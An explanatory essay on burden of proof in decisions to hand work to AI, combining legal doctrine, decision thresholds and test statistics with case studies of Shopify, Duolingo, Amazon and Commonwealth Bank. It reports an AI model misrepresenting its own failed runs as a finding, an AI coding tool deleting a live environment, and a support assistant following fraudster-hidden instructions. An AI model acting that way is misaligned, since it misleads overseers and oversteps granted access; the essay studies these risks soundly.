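# Who bears the burden of proof when organizations decide to hand tasks to AI

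## What a burden of proof is and how it settles a decision to use AI

Whoever bears the burden of proof for a claim must produce evidence for it and convince the decision-maker, or lose. The idea comes from the courts, where a judge has to reach a decision even if there isn't enough evidence. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes Black's Law Dictionary, under which the burden determines which litigant "loses when there is no evidence on a question". The same litigant loses if the court cannot work out the answer.

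When a bank considers using a voice bot to answer its phones, or a state considers using software to renew prescriptions, nobody can be certain beforehand how well the system will do. A handover is a decision to let an artificial intelligence (AI) system do a task that people did or would otherwise do. Some rule, written or habitual, determines who has to provide evidence about the handover and what happens if nobody does.

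Suppose an energy supplier receives 50,000 complaints a year, and its software team wants an AI system to read them and send the replies. The team is the proposer, the party that wants the handover. The head of the complaints desk is the objector, who wants people to keep the task, or at least wants the company to wait. The chief operating officer is the judge, who decides whether the evidence is enough. The evidence is limited to a test on 100 old complaints, in which staff found no serious failures, such as the system treating a report of a gas smell as a billing query.

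Suppose the officer sees no sign of danger in the 100 cases but thinks they are too few to show much. If the company lets AI take over a task only once the proposer has shown that it is safe, the officer leaves the complaints with the staff. If the company lets AI take over unless an objector shows that it is dangerous, the system goes live, even though the officer's opinion of the evidence is the same.

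In the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the outcome changed with the burden of proof. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, rejected the education plan drawn up by the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, and asked the schools to pay for a private school. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the schools. After a federal court moved the burden to the schools, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the party seeking relief, so the parents lost.

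Justice O'Connor, who wrote the majority opinion, thought that very few cases would be so evenly balanced. That may well be true of hearings, where both sides bring documents and witnesses, but it is less reassuring for a company whose only evidence is 100 old complaints.

### The parts of a burden

Lawyers split the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge is still unsure after hearing everything. The two can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, according to the evidence textbook chapter *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defense has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it was not self-defense. The burden of production is also much lighter. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* reports that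 lawyers sometimes put it as low as a "scintilla" of evidence.

Both duties can arise in handovers. The energy supplier could require the objector to produce one bad reply, then require the proposer to persuade the officer that the system is safe despite it. Or it could ask the software team only to file a test report. The team would then carry a burden of production but no burden of persuasion, since nobody would have to find the report convincing.

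The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the judge accepts the claim. American civil courts ordinarily use the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is more demanding, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard can change without the burden moving. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had to prove that its sales representatives were exempt from the law on overtime pay. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence, and the company lost. The U.S. Supreme Court lowered the standard to preponderance but kept the burden on the company, and sent the case back. The Court reasoned that preponderance lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion".

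Organizations often don't separate the judge from the parties the way courts do. If the software team proposing the AI also decides whether its own test report is good enough, it can interpret even a strict written standard as loosely as it wants.

That leaves timing and the default. The default is what happens when nobody produces enough evidence either way. *Schaffer* involved two defaults. One determined who lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. The other, the "stay-put" provision, kept a child in the current school placement during the dispute. A company can likewise leave a task with its staff until the dispute is resolved, or switch the system on and hear objections afterwards. Pre-deployment evidence is evidence that the proposer completes before the system does the task for real.

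The law usually places the burden of proof on the party that wants to change the status quo. For AI, that is the person proposing to use it, but only as long as the status quo is that people do the work. A chief executive can redefine the status quo with one memo. Once AI is the normal way of working, the employee who wants to keep a person on the task becomes the one asking for an exception.

The Schaffers made a competing argument, that nobody should have to prove facts that only the other side knows. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that schools have a natural advantage in information, but pointed out that the law already required them to open their records to parents and gave parents who disagreed with the school's evaluation a right to an independent one at public expense. In the overtime case, the employees asked for a higher standard of proof because employers control much of the evidence,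 and the Court refused. The school ruling relied on protections that may be missing when an organization hands a task to AI. The head of a complaints desk, for example, may have no right to the system's logs and no budget for an outside expert.

### How sure the judge has to be

The right standard depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let G be the gain if the handover turns out well and L the loss if it turns out badly, both compared with leaving the task to people. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence so far, that it will turn out well. Going ahead is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and keeping the task with people is worth zero. Going ahead is the better choice when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

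p > L / (L + G).

If the loss from a bad handover equals the gain from a good one, the threshold is 0.5, the preponderance standard. If the loss is nineteen times the gain, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The formula already accounts for delay, because a judge who rejects a good system loses G, in slower replies and staff hours, and a judge who approves a bad one loses L.

People in several fields have derived this formula separately. The legal scholar John Kaplan used it for verdicts. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same formula with Di in place of L and Dg in place of G. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic,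 Hozo and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived it for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

In *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, the economist Talbot Page (1983) gives the example of a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Ten million women take it, and each gains relief worth $30, for a total of $300 million. If the drug causes birth defects, 1,000 children suffer harm valued at $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. Banning the drug if it is harmless therefore loses $300 million, while allowing it if it is harmful loses a net $700 million, because the women still get their relief. With G at 300 and L at 700, regulators should allow the drug only if the probability that it is harmless exceeds 0.7. Equivalently, Page says they should act against it once the probability of harm passes 0.3. An even-odds standard would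 be right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

Page also applied the rule to 1,000 hypothetical cases of varying strength. A court that followed it faithfully should expect to let 30 harmful chemicals through and penalize 340 harmless ones. The errors from any other cutoff would do more total harm, so the 340 wrongful penalties don't show that the court is badly run. An organization that sets a high bar for AI systems should likewise expect to reject many that would have worked.

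The threshold depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Page criticized earlier writers for looking at the $1 million changing hands between one plaintiff and one company and missing the cost to everyone affected by similar decisions later. Suppose the energy supplier keeps all of G, L is nineteen times G, and customers bear nine-tenths of L. The company's own loss is then 1.9G, so its private threshold is about 0.66, while the threshold for everyone together is 0.95. An officer could approve the system in good faith at 0.7 and still make a bad decision for the customers.

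The formula assumes that the judge can get no more information, as Djulbegovic and colleagues stress for their medical version, but a company can usually test further, or hand over a small share of the complaints and watch the results. The medical thresholds also often look implausible compared with what doctors do, partly because people weigh harms and benefits differently. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes add that a rule which looks right case by case may have bad effects on the system as a whole. Proposers and objectors learn what the judge will accept and respond to it, and economic models of who chooses to run a test are meant to capture this response.

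The threshold also determines when the burden matters. If the proposer must show with probability 0.95 that the system is good, the system goes ahead only when p is above 0.95. If the objector must show with probability 0.95 that the system is bad, it goes ahead unless p is below 0.05. When p is between 0.05 and 0.95, the outcome depends only on who bears the burden. Under the preponderance standard, the burden matters only when p is exactly 0.5, which is why Justice O'Connor could expect it to matter so rarely. Page makes the general point that a burden rule settles both who wins if the judge is undecided and what "undecided" means.

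### How many cases it takes

Thin evidence tends to fall inside that band. Suppose the complaints system fails seriously once in 1,000 cases, which makes about 50 serious failures a year at 50,000 complaints. The head of the complaints desk has time to check 100 cases, drawn at random. The chance that one case goes well is 0.999, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. The objector therefore has only a 9.5% chance of seeing any failure at all, despite being right about the danger.

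If the software team bears the burden instead, it might have to show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. To do that, it needs enough consecutive cases without a serious failure that a system failing at that rate would produce such a run at most 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n of about 2,995. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer: if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean cases support a rate below 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials.

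*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The upper limits on the true rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

At ten minutes a case, the objector's 100 cases take about 17 hours of work and the proposer's 3,000 take 500. The longer test can also reject a good system. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than the company requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000, and the company would reject it if it insisted on no failures. The company could allow one failure and keep the same confidence, but the team would then need to test about 4,740 cases.

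A 95% confidence level is also different from a 0.95 probability that the system is good. Suppose the officer initially thinks it equally likely that the system fails once in 1,000 cases (bad) or once in 10,000 (good). The probability that it is good rises from 0.50 to 0.52 after 100 cases without a failure, and to 0.94 after 3,000. If L equals G, the 100 cases are just enough to justify going ahead. If L is nineteen times G, even the 3,000 fall slightly short. A sceptic who starts with a lower probability that the system is good would want many more cases, and an optimist would want fewer.

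All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists that as one of three conditions for a safety test, along with a large enough sample and some reason to think that good results carry over to inputs outside the test. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful behavior. If a harm occurs in 1% of trials, 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5%. But for any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that the system has that rate rather than half that rate. A proposer who has to rule out a very rare disaster therefore needs some kind of evidence other than a count of clean trials.

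The objector is in a better position than the 9.5% figure suggests if they know which cases to test. Kaur gives an example in which testers have a method that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One attempt that draws no harmful output is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. An experienced complaints clerk who tests the AI on the twenty strangest gas-leak letters of the past decade may learn more than a colleague who samples letters at random.

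Somebody also has to notice the failures. When a medical study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. A customer who believes a wrong but polite answer won't complain again, so a count of repeat complaints will miss the error.

### Five questions for any handover

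Anyone who wants to understand how an organization decides whether to hand a task to AI can ask who must show what, to whom, by what standard, and when, and what happens if no one offers evidence.

A burden of proof specifies what must be shown, to whom, and to what standard. The evidence needed depends on the claim. Showing that an AI system fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes 3,000 cases without a failure. Showing that it does no worse than the staff also requires a count of the staff's own failures, which the company may never have made. Whoever proposes using the system may also turn out to be the judge of the evidence. The standard may be a number, or a word such as "adequate" whose meaning the judge decides.

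Who bears the risk depends on whether an organization collects its evidence before or after launch. The energy supplier could collect its 3,000 cases before launch, which would take 500 staff hours. It could also go live and collect them in about three weeks, but a system that fails seriously once in 1,000 cases would then be expected to produce three serious failures among real customers.

If nobody shows whether an AI system should handle complaints, the burden of proof determines whether the work stays with staff or goes to the system. The precautionary principle, broadly the view that uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay protection against it, favors leaving the work with staff. A company that tells its managers to use AI unless they can show why not has chosen the opposite default.

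## Shopify, Duolingo and Amazon: company rules that make AI the default

In late March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, sent all staff a memo about AI. He wrote that any team wanting more people or resources would first have to "demonstrate why they cannot get" the work done with AI. He posted the memo on X in early April, saying that someone was already leaking it.

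Under this rule, a team that wants to hire is the objector, because it wants a person to do work that the company would rather give to AI. Lütke didn't say who judges the team's case, so whoever approves new posts presumably decides. The team must "demonstrate" that AI can't do the work, but the rule sets no numerical threshold. *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs* (Nolan, 2025) reported this as a duty to "prove", which sounds stricter, and a manager at Shopify could have read the requirement either way.

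If the team demonstrates nothing, it gets no extra staff. AI doesn't necessarily take over the work, though. The team might work longer hours or let the queue grow. It might also start pasting customers' questions into a chatbot, and so hand work to AI without anyone deciding on the change or testing it.

Lütke also added questions about AI use to performance reviews. He suspected that many people give up after one disappointing prompt, and thought his earlier encouragement to experiment had been "too much of a suggestion". This puts employees who object in an awkward position. If they report that AI failed at a task, either the tool can't do it or they are bad at using it, and the company now grades them on that skill.

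The rule's effect is hard to judge because new posts were probably scarce even before teams had to show that AI couldn't do the work. According to Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI*, Shopify had already shrunk from 11,600 employees in 2022 to 8,100 at the end of 2024 while growing at least 21% a year.

### What a support team would have to show

Suppose a company with Shopify's rule has ten people answering shop owners' questions about late payouts. Each person answers 40 a day at 12 minutes each, which fills an eight-hour day. When questions rise from 400 to 480 a day, the team asks for two more people.

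The team would first have to give AI a fair try. To convince a chief executive who thinks people give up after one prompt, it spends a few days connecting an assistant to its help pages and past answers. It then picks 100 recent questions at random, has the assistant answer them, and asks an experienced colleague to mark the assistant's answers and the staff's without knowing which are which. Marking all 200 answers at four minutes each takes about 13 hours.

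Suppose 30 of the assistant's 100 answers are unacceptable. The team might think it has won, since no manager would keep an employee who got 30% of answers wrong. But the company can reply that staff could check the assistant's drafts and rewrite the bad ones. If checking takes four minutes and rewriting takes the usual 12, the average time per question is

4 + 12f minutes,

where f is the share of drafts that staff have to rewrite. With f at 0.3, the average is 7.6 minutes. The 480 questions then take about 61 hours of work a day, and the ten people have 80. The team loses.

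To show that ten people are too few, the team needs an average above ten minutes, so f, the share of bad answers, has to exceed 0.5. If the colleague rejects 60 of the 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 50% to 69%, just enough to show that more than half are bad. Even at 60%, the work would need only 11.2 people, which justifies one of the team's two hires and about a fifth of the other.

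So the team can meet the burden with a modest test, at least when AI fails often, but finding the time is difficult. An understaffed team has to spare someone for several days to show that it needs more people, and if it can't, it gets the same answer as a team whose test failed.

### What nobody has to check

Suppose that one draft in 1,000 tells a shop owner to change the payout account in a way that sends the money to a stranger. Rewriting those drafts adds 0.012 minutes, less than a second, to the average time per question, so the case for hiring barely changes. But over 250 working days a year, the assistant would write about 120 such drafts. The team's 100 questions, like the energy supplier's 100 complaints, would probably include none of them. If the checkers are tired or trust the assistant, some of the drafts will reach shop owners.

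The rule gives the team no reason to look for such failures and doesn't require anyone else to. The same is true of security risks. An assistant that can read merchants' accounts might follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a support message, but the team gets approval to hire by showing that the assistant is slow or wrong, whether or not it is secure.

A test on this month's questions also can't detect a later loss of skills. New support staff usually learn on easy questions. If AI answers all of those, in three years the company may have few people who know payouts well enough to check the drafts.

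Shopify may well have separate rules on privacy and security, and Lütke was writing about hiring and habits. His memo also encouraged people to share their failures in using AI as well as their successes. But the hiring rule applies only when a team asks for staff, so a team that quietly hands its questions to an assistant instead doesn't have to demonstrate anything.

### Whether a team can prove a negative

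Forrester, a research and advisory firm, listed the hiring rule among the things Shopify got wrong, under the heading "You can't prove a negative". It argued that companies already struggle to show what AI is worth financially, that most AI helps workers without replacing them, and that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist.

The objection holds if the rule means a team has to show that no AI system, however well set up, could do the work. No number of failed attempts would be enough, because the judge can always suggest a better prompt. Lütke also asked teams to imagine what their area would look like if autonomous AI agents had already joined them, a scenario that teams have no way to test.

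People prove narrower negatives all the time, though, as when they open the fridge to show that there is no milk. The support team can show that, after three days of setup, the assistant the company pays for gave unacceptable answers to 60 of 100 payout questions in June. That claim specifies the tool, the task, the effort and the date, and a sceptical manager can repeat the test. If the manager agrees to the three days beforehand, they can't reasonably say later that the team should have spent a fourth.

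Forrester's point about measurement still holds. If AI's contribution is hard to measure, it is as hard for the team that wants a person as for the executive who wants AI, and under the rule the executive then gets their way.

A narrow claim can also go out of date while the new employee is still in the job. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, for which human evaluators compare AI agents' work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In a later round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. Someone who said "AI can't do this project" about every project at the start would have been right 97.5% of the time. If the newer agent also succeeded on every project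 the first one did, about one in seven of those correct claims had since become false.

That could reasonably lead a manager to offer a one-year contract instead of a permanent post. It is a weaker reason to refuse to hire, because the questions need answering this year.

### How Epoch AI tested its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has run the kind of test that Shopify's rule seems to call for. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

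*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results graded by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye counted that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had handed it in.

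The details are more useful to a manager than the average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A reader who saw only the finished report might have believed it. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's charts. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

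The test could also come out in AI's favor. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group has partly automated that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A company that relied on the index alone could have concluded that those two were ready for the work.

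Epoch's question was narrower than the one a hiring manager faces. The models worked alone and had one attempt, whereas an employee can correct a model's draft. The payout example also shows that a system can fail a third of the time and still remove the need for a hire. Epoch's staff wrote the standard and did the grading, and they have some interest in the outcome. Eleven tasks are enough to show that a model often falls short, but too few to measure how often it does something disastrous. Still, Epoch found out which tasks it could hand over before relying on AI for them.

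### Duolingo drops one rule out of five

On April 28, 2025, a few weeks after Lütke's memo, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the language-learning company would be "AI-first". His memo, which Willison (2025) quotes, set five "constructive constraints". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, look for AI use when hiring, and evaluate it in performance reviews. A team would get new staff only if it could not "automate more of their work". Most departments would also have projects to fundamentally change how they worked.

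Duolingo's staffing rule is harsher than Shopify's. A Shopify team had to show that AI couldn't do the work it wanted done, while a Duolingo team had to show that it couldn't automate any more of its work, including tasks unrelated to the new post. A team short of illustrators could be refused a new one because it still wrote its weekly reports by hand.

In the longer text reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI*, von Ahn wrote that the company would rather move urgently and accept "occasional small hits on quality" than miss the moment. He also argued that without AI it would take decades to produce enough lessons for all of Duolingo's learners. In the threshold formula's terms, he judged that L, the loss from a bad handover, was small and G, the gain from a good one, was large. If L is a quarter of G, going ahead makes sense whenever the chance of success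 is above 0.2.

Accepting small hits on quality seems about right for an awkward sentence in a Spanish exercise, which does little harm and is easy for an editor to fix. But Duolingo's rules covered the whole company, and a mistake in billing or children's data would be more serious. The contractors also had no say in what counted as work that AI "can handle". Duolingo both proposed giving work to AI and judged whether AI could do it.

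The public reacted badly, and some longtime users said they were deleting the app. In August 2025 von Ahn told the New York Times that he hadn't given enough context. Fortune (2025) reported his assurance that Duolingo had never laid off any full-time employees and didn't plan to, which didn't cover contractors.

The rule on reviews lasted less than a year. In *‘I’m not going to force you’*, Munis (2026) reported in April 2026 that Duolingo had stopped evaluating employees on their use of AI. Von Ahn said some employees had begun to ask whether the company wanted AI for AI's sake. He now wanted people to do their jobs as well as possible, and he wouldn't force them to use AI where it couldn't help. He added that AI-written code could be hard to debug and that AI didn't reliably write stories for the app.

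This let employees decide again how to do their own tasks. They no longer have to justify working by hand, and their managers judge the result. But Munis reports no change to the other four rules, and neither von Ahn's remarks nor the company's statement to her addressed the rule on new staff. So a Duolingo employee may be free to write a story without AI while their team still has to show it has nothing left to automate before hiring another writer. The company's statement that AI tools don't "replace the people building Duolingo" doesn't settle what a team has to show or what happens to contractors.

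### Amazon and the argument over its outages

Press reports say that Amazon set a target for 80% of its engineers to use Kiro, its AI coding tool, every week. A target like this puts a burden on reluctant engineers without giving them a chance to explain why they are reluctant. Someone who avoids Kiro for a good reason lowers the percentage as much as someone who avoids it out of habit.

In mid-December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

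Amazon answered in February 2026 that user error caused the interruption. Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem.

These accounts fit together fairly well. An engineer gave a tool too much power, and the tool used it. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers rely on. The burden is now on engineers who want that access to satisfy a colleague first, whether or not AI is involved. Amazon could have introduced this requirement before Kiro was able to delete anything.

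The argument about Amazon's shopping site is harder to resolve. The site and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve any AI-assisted change.

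Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI were false. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

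Part of the disagreement is about categories, because the wiki incident was AI-assisted but involved no AI-written code, so both descriptions can be accurate. The number of such incidents and the approval rule are in real dispute. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document before the meeting. Roytburg also reports that CNBC had seen Treadwell's promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. This promise suggests some extra checking but doesn't show a rule about senior approval. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, took Amazon's two rebuttals in three weeks as a sign that the company was "coping", but the tone of a blog post is poor evidence about the cause of an outage.

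The deletion matters for the burden of proof whatever the reason for it. Where AI is the default, an engineer who wants to slow its adoption has to point to harm that AI caused, and the company's managers write the incident reports. If they record an outage as user error, the engineer loses a piece of evidence. Amazon may still have been right to record it that way.

A longer list of incidents would not prove much either, because judging whether AI-assisted changes are riskier requires comparing their failure rate with that of other changes. Neither Amazon's post nor the Financial Times report includes those rates. Job cuts are a competing explanation. Several engineers told the newspaper that the cuts had left them dealing with more urgent incidents, though Amazon disputes that too.

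### The case for making AI the default

The best argument for these mandates is that people put off learning things that would help them. Suppose an employee needs 20 hours to learn to use an AI tool well, and the tool then saves ten minutes a day. The employee breaks even only after 120 working days, and has daily deadlines to meet in the meantime. Lütke had tried invitations and demonstrations and concluded that people needed a push. Employees who fear for their jobs also have a reason to avoid finding out what AI can do.

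Surveys don't show how much of the reluctance is habit. Munis cites one by the software company WalkMe, in which more than a third of employees had skipped using AI for a task because it would interrupt their work or take up time. Some were probably avoiding the 20 hours. Others had probably tried the tool and found it slower, as the payout team would if it had to rewrite more than two-thirds of the drafts.

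One could also argue for placing the burden on the team because it knows the work, much as the Schaffers wanted the burden on the better-informed schools. A chief executive could not write a good test for payout questions. But a team knows much less about security flaws in the tool or what happens to a customer after a wrong answer, so this argument supports asking the team about quality and somebody else about security and the effects on customers.

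Models have also improved enough that old decisions not to give them a task are worth revisiting, and Epoch's chart-making task is a small example. Von Ahn said in April 2026 that AI was not yet better than people at coding. By October, Epoch was finding that coding was among the leading models' strongest skills, though they still weren't good enough at it for Epoch to hand over whole projects.

Much office work is easy to undo. Lütke wanted AI to dominate the prototype stage of projects, where a bad prototype wastes only an afternoon. Requiring 3,000 clean test cases before anyone may use AI to draft a slide would waste far more time than it saved. For work like this, the easiest way to test the tool is to try it, so a rule that makes people try it is reasonable.

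How easily a mistake can be undone depends as much on what the company lets the tool access as on the task. Kiro was doing ordinary engineering work in December, but it had permission to delete a live environment. Staffing decisions also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A company that refuses a team a new hire can approve one a few months later, but a company that lets contractors or support staff go may find that they have taken other jobs. Some companies have had to ask people back.

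## Commonwealth Bank: a claim about a voice bot tested only after a dispute

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told 45 call-centre staff that their jobs were redundant. In August it apologized and told them they could stay. The rules at Shopify and Duolingo put the burden of proof on teams that wanted to hire. At Commonwealth Bank the jobs already existed and the AI system was already running, and the bank had to defend its reasons only when a union challenged them.

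The bank's voice bot, software that talks to people on the phone, went live on the enquiries line in June. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, it works out what callers want and passes them to a specialist when necessary. The bank said this left staff free for harder calls.

The bank confirmed the job cuts on July 29, Reuters (2025) reported. According to ITPro, the bank attributed the cuts to the bot reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, did not oppose the technology. In *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, it asked the bank to retrain people whose work the bot took over.

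Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union asked for evidence, and complains in *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank never backed up the figure of 2,000, withheld its health and safety risk assessment, and would not explain how it had chosen the roles.

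The union then took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. The Commission had a hearing listed for August 25, but by August 21 the bank had given in. It let the 45 workers choose whether to keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

### What the bank admitted

The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that this was an error, and that the roles were not redundant. It said it should have been more thorough and was reviewing its internal processes.

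It did not say that the bot had failed or that the figure of 2,000 was wrong. According to Lee, in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the Australian Financial Review went further and reported that the bank had conceded that calls had risen. The union called the claim of falling calls "an outright lie", but the bank did not admit to lying. By the union's own account, management said it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would last for months. If so, managers may have known that calls were rising and expected the rise to pass.

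Later accounts simplified the story. Quartz reported that the bot had "buckled under the workload" and generated a surge in calls. The bank's statement supports neither claim, and the bank announced no change to the bot.

### What an employer has to prove

Section 389 of the Fair Work Act 2009, which the High Court of Australia's *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025) sets out in full, defines genuine redundancy. A dismissal qualifies if the employer "no longer required the person's job to be performed by anyone" because its operational requirements had changed. The employer must also have met any duty to consult about the redundancy under a modern award, which sets minimum terms for an industry or occupation, or an enterprise agreement, which a company negotiates with its staff. Even then, the redundancy isn't genuine if it would have been reasonable to redeploy the person within the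 business or an associated one.

A claim of unfair dismissal fails if the redundancy was genuine. If it wasn't, the Commission still has to decide whether the dismissal was unfair.

The award or agreement determines what the duty to consult requires. HopgoodGanim's *Avoiding pitfalls in redundancy* advises employers to discuss redeployment where relevant, and warns that skipping a required consultation defeats the defense even if consulting would have changed nothing. Section 389 doesn't mention call records or test results.

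In *David Williamson v AHG Newcastle Pty Ltd T/A AP Eagers* (2020), the Fair Work Commission explained that the employer must provide the evidence of why a job is no longer needed, because it has direct knowledge of the reasons. The Schaffers made much the same argument about American schools and lost. The standard is the balance of probabilities, the Australian name for preponderance. The Commission also ordinarily expects the employer to show what it did to find the person other work. An employer that brings no evidence can't rely on the defense.

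An employer can meet this burden with its own managers' testimony. Williamson ran human resources for a group of car dealerships until a merger, when the company offered him a new job at $80,000 instead of $100,000. He argued that it was his old job under another title. Managers testified that the new job was more junior and had no team to manage, and he lost. He had called two of those managers, and the Commission had ordered them to attend. The company didn't have to consult him because no award or agreement covered him.

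The High Court also held that the employer's decision to drop a job need not have been reasonable, so at an unfair dismissal hearing Commonwealth Bank would not have had to show that the bot worked well or that relying on it was wise. It would have had to show that it no longer needed the 45 jobs, and the overtime would have counted against that claim.

In redeployment disputes, by contrast, the Commission itself judges what would have been reasonable. Helensburgh Coal dismissed miners during the pandemic while contractors kept working at the mine. The High Court ruled that the Commission could consider whether the company should have given the miners some of the contractors' work. Similar questions could arise when a bank cuts jobs while hiring elsewhere. HR Leader reported that the union accused Commonwealth Bank of breaching its enterprise agreement by moving Australian jobs to its Indian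 subsidiary, and that the bank denied this.

These rules come from claims by people who had already lost their jobs. The 45 workers still had theirs, and their union brought the dispute, so the Commission might have handled the evidence differently. An employee without a union would have had to wait to be dismissed before applying. The employer bears the burden of proof, but if nobody complains, it can cut the jobs without meeting that burden.

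### Why a fall in calls isn't enough

Suppose a bank changes its login system in May, and thousands of locked-out customers phone for help. Staff answer 20,000 calls a week that month. The bank switches on a voice bot in June, and in July staff answer 18,000 calls a week. By then most of the locked-out customers are back in their accounts and would have stopped calling anyway, so the drop of 2,000 calls a week may not be due to the bot.

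The bank could have measured the bot's effect by randomly sending half of July's callers to the bot and the other half to the old phone menu. Suppose staff received 9,000 calls a week from the bot half and 9,200 from the menu half. Staff would then receive 18,000 calls a week if the bot answered every caller and 18,400 if the menu did, so the bot would save 400 calls a week. The other 1,600 calls in the bank's claimed weekly drop of 2,000 would have disappeared without the bot.

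One week of this wouldn't settle the matter. If a bank splits 18,200 calls at random, chance alone would produce a gap of 135 or more about a third of the time, so a gap of 200 is weak evidence. After four weeks the gap would be about 800, and chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000.

A fair test would also count the customers who hang up on the bot, call back the next day, or spend longer with staff because the bot sent them to the wrong place. In the simple count, a customer who gives up in frustration looks like a reduction in staff workload because they never reach an employee.

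Rising calls don't show that a bot has failed, either. Suppose a wave of scams adds 3,000 calls a week while the bot removes 2,000. Staff then answer 1,000 more calls than before, even though the bot works as the bank claimed. Commonwealth Bank could have been right that the bot reduced calls while its staff were right that they had more to answer. The bank would still have been wrong to cut the jobs, because the number of people it needs depends on all the calls that arrive.

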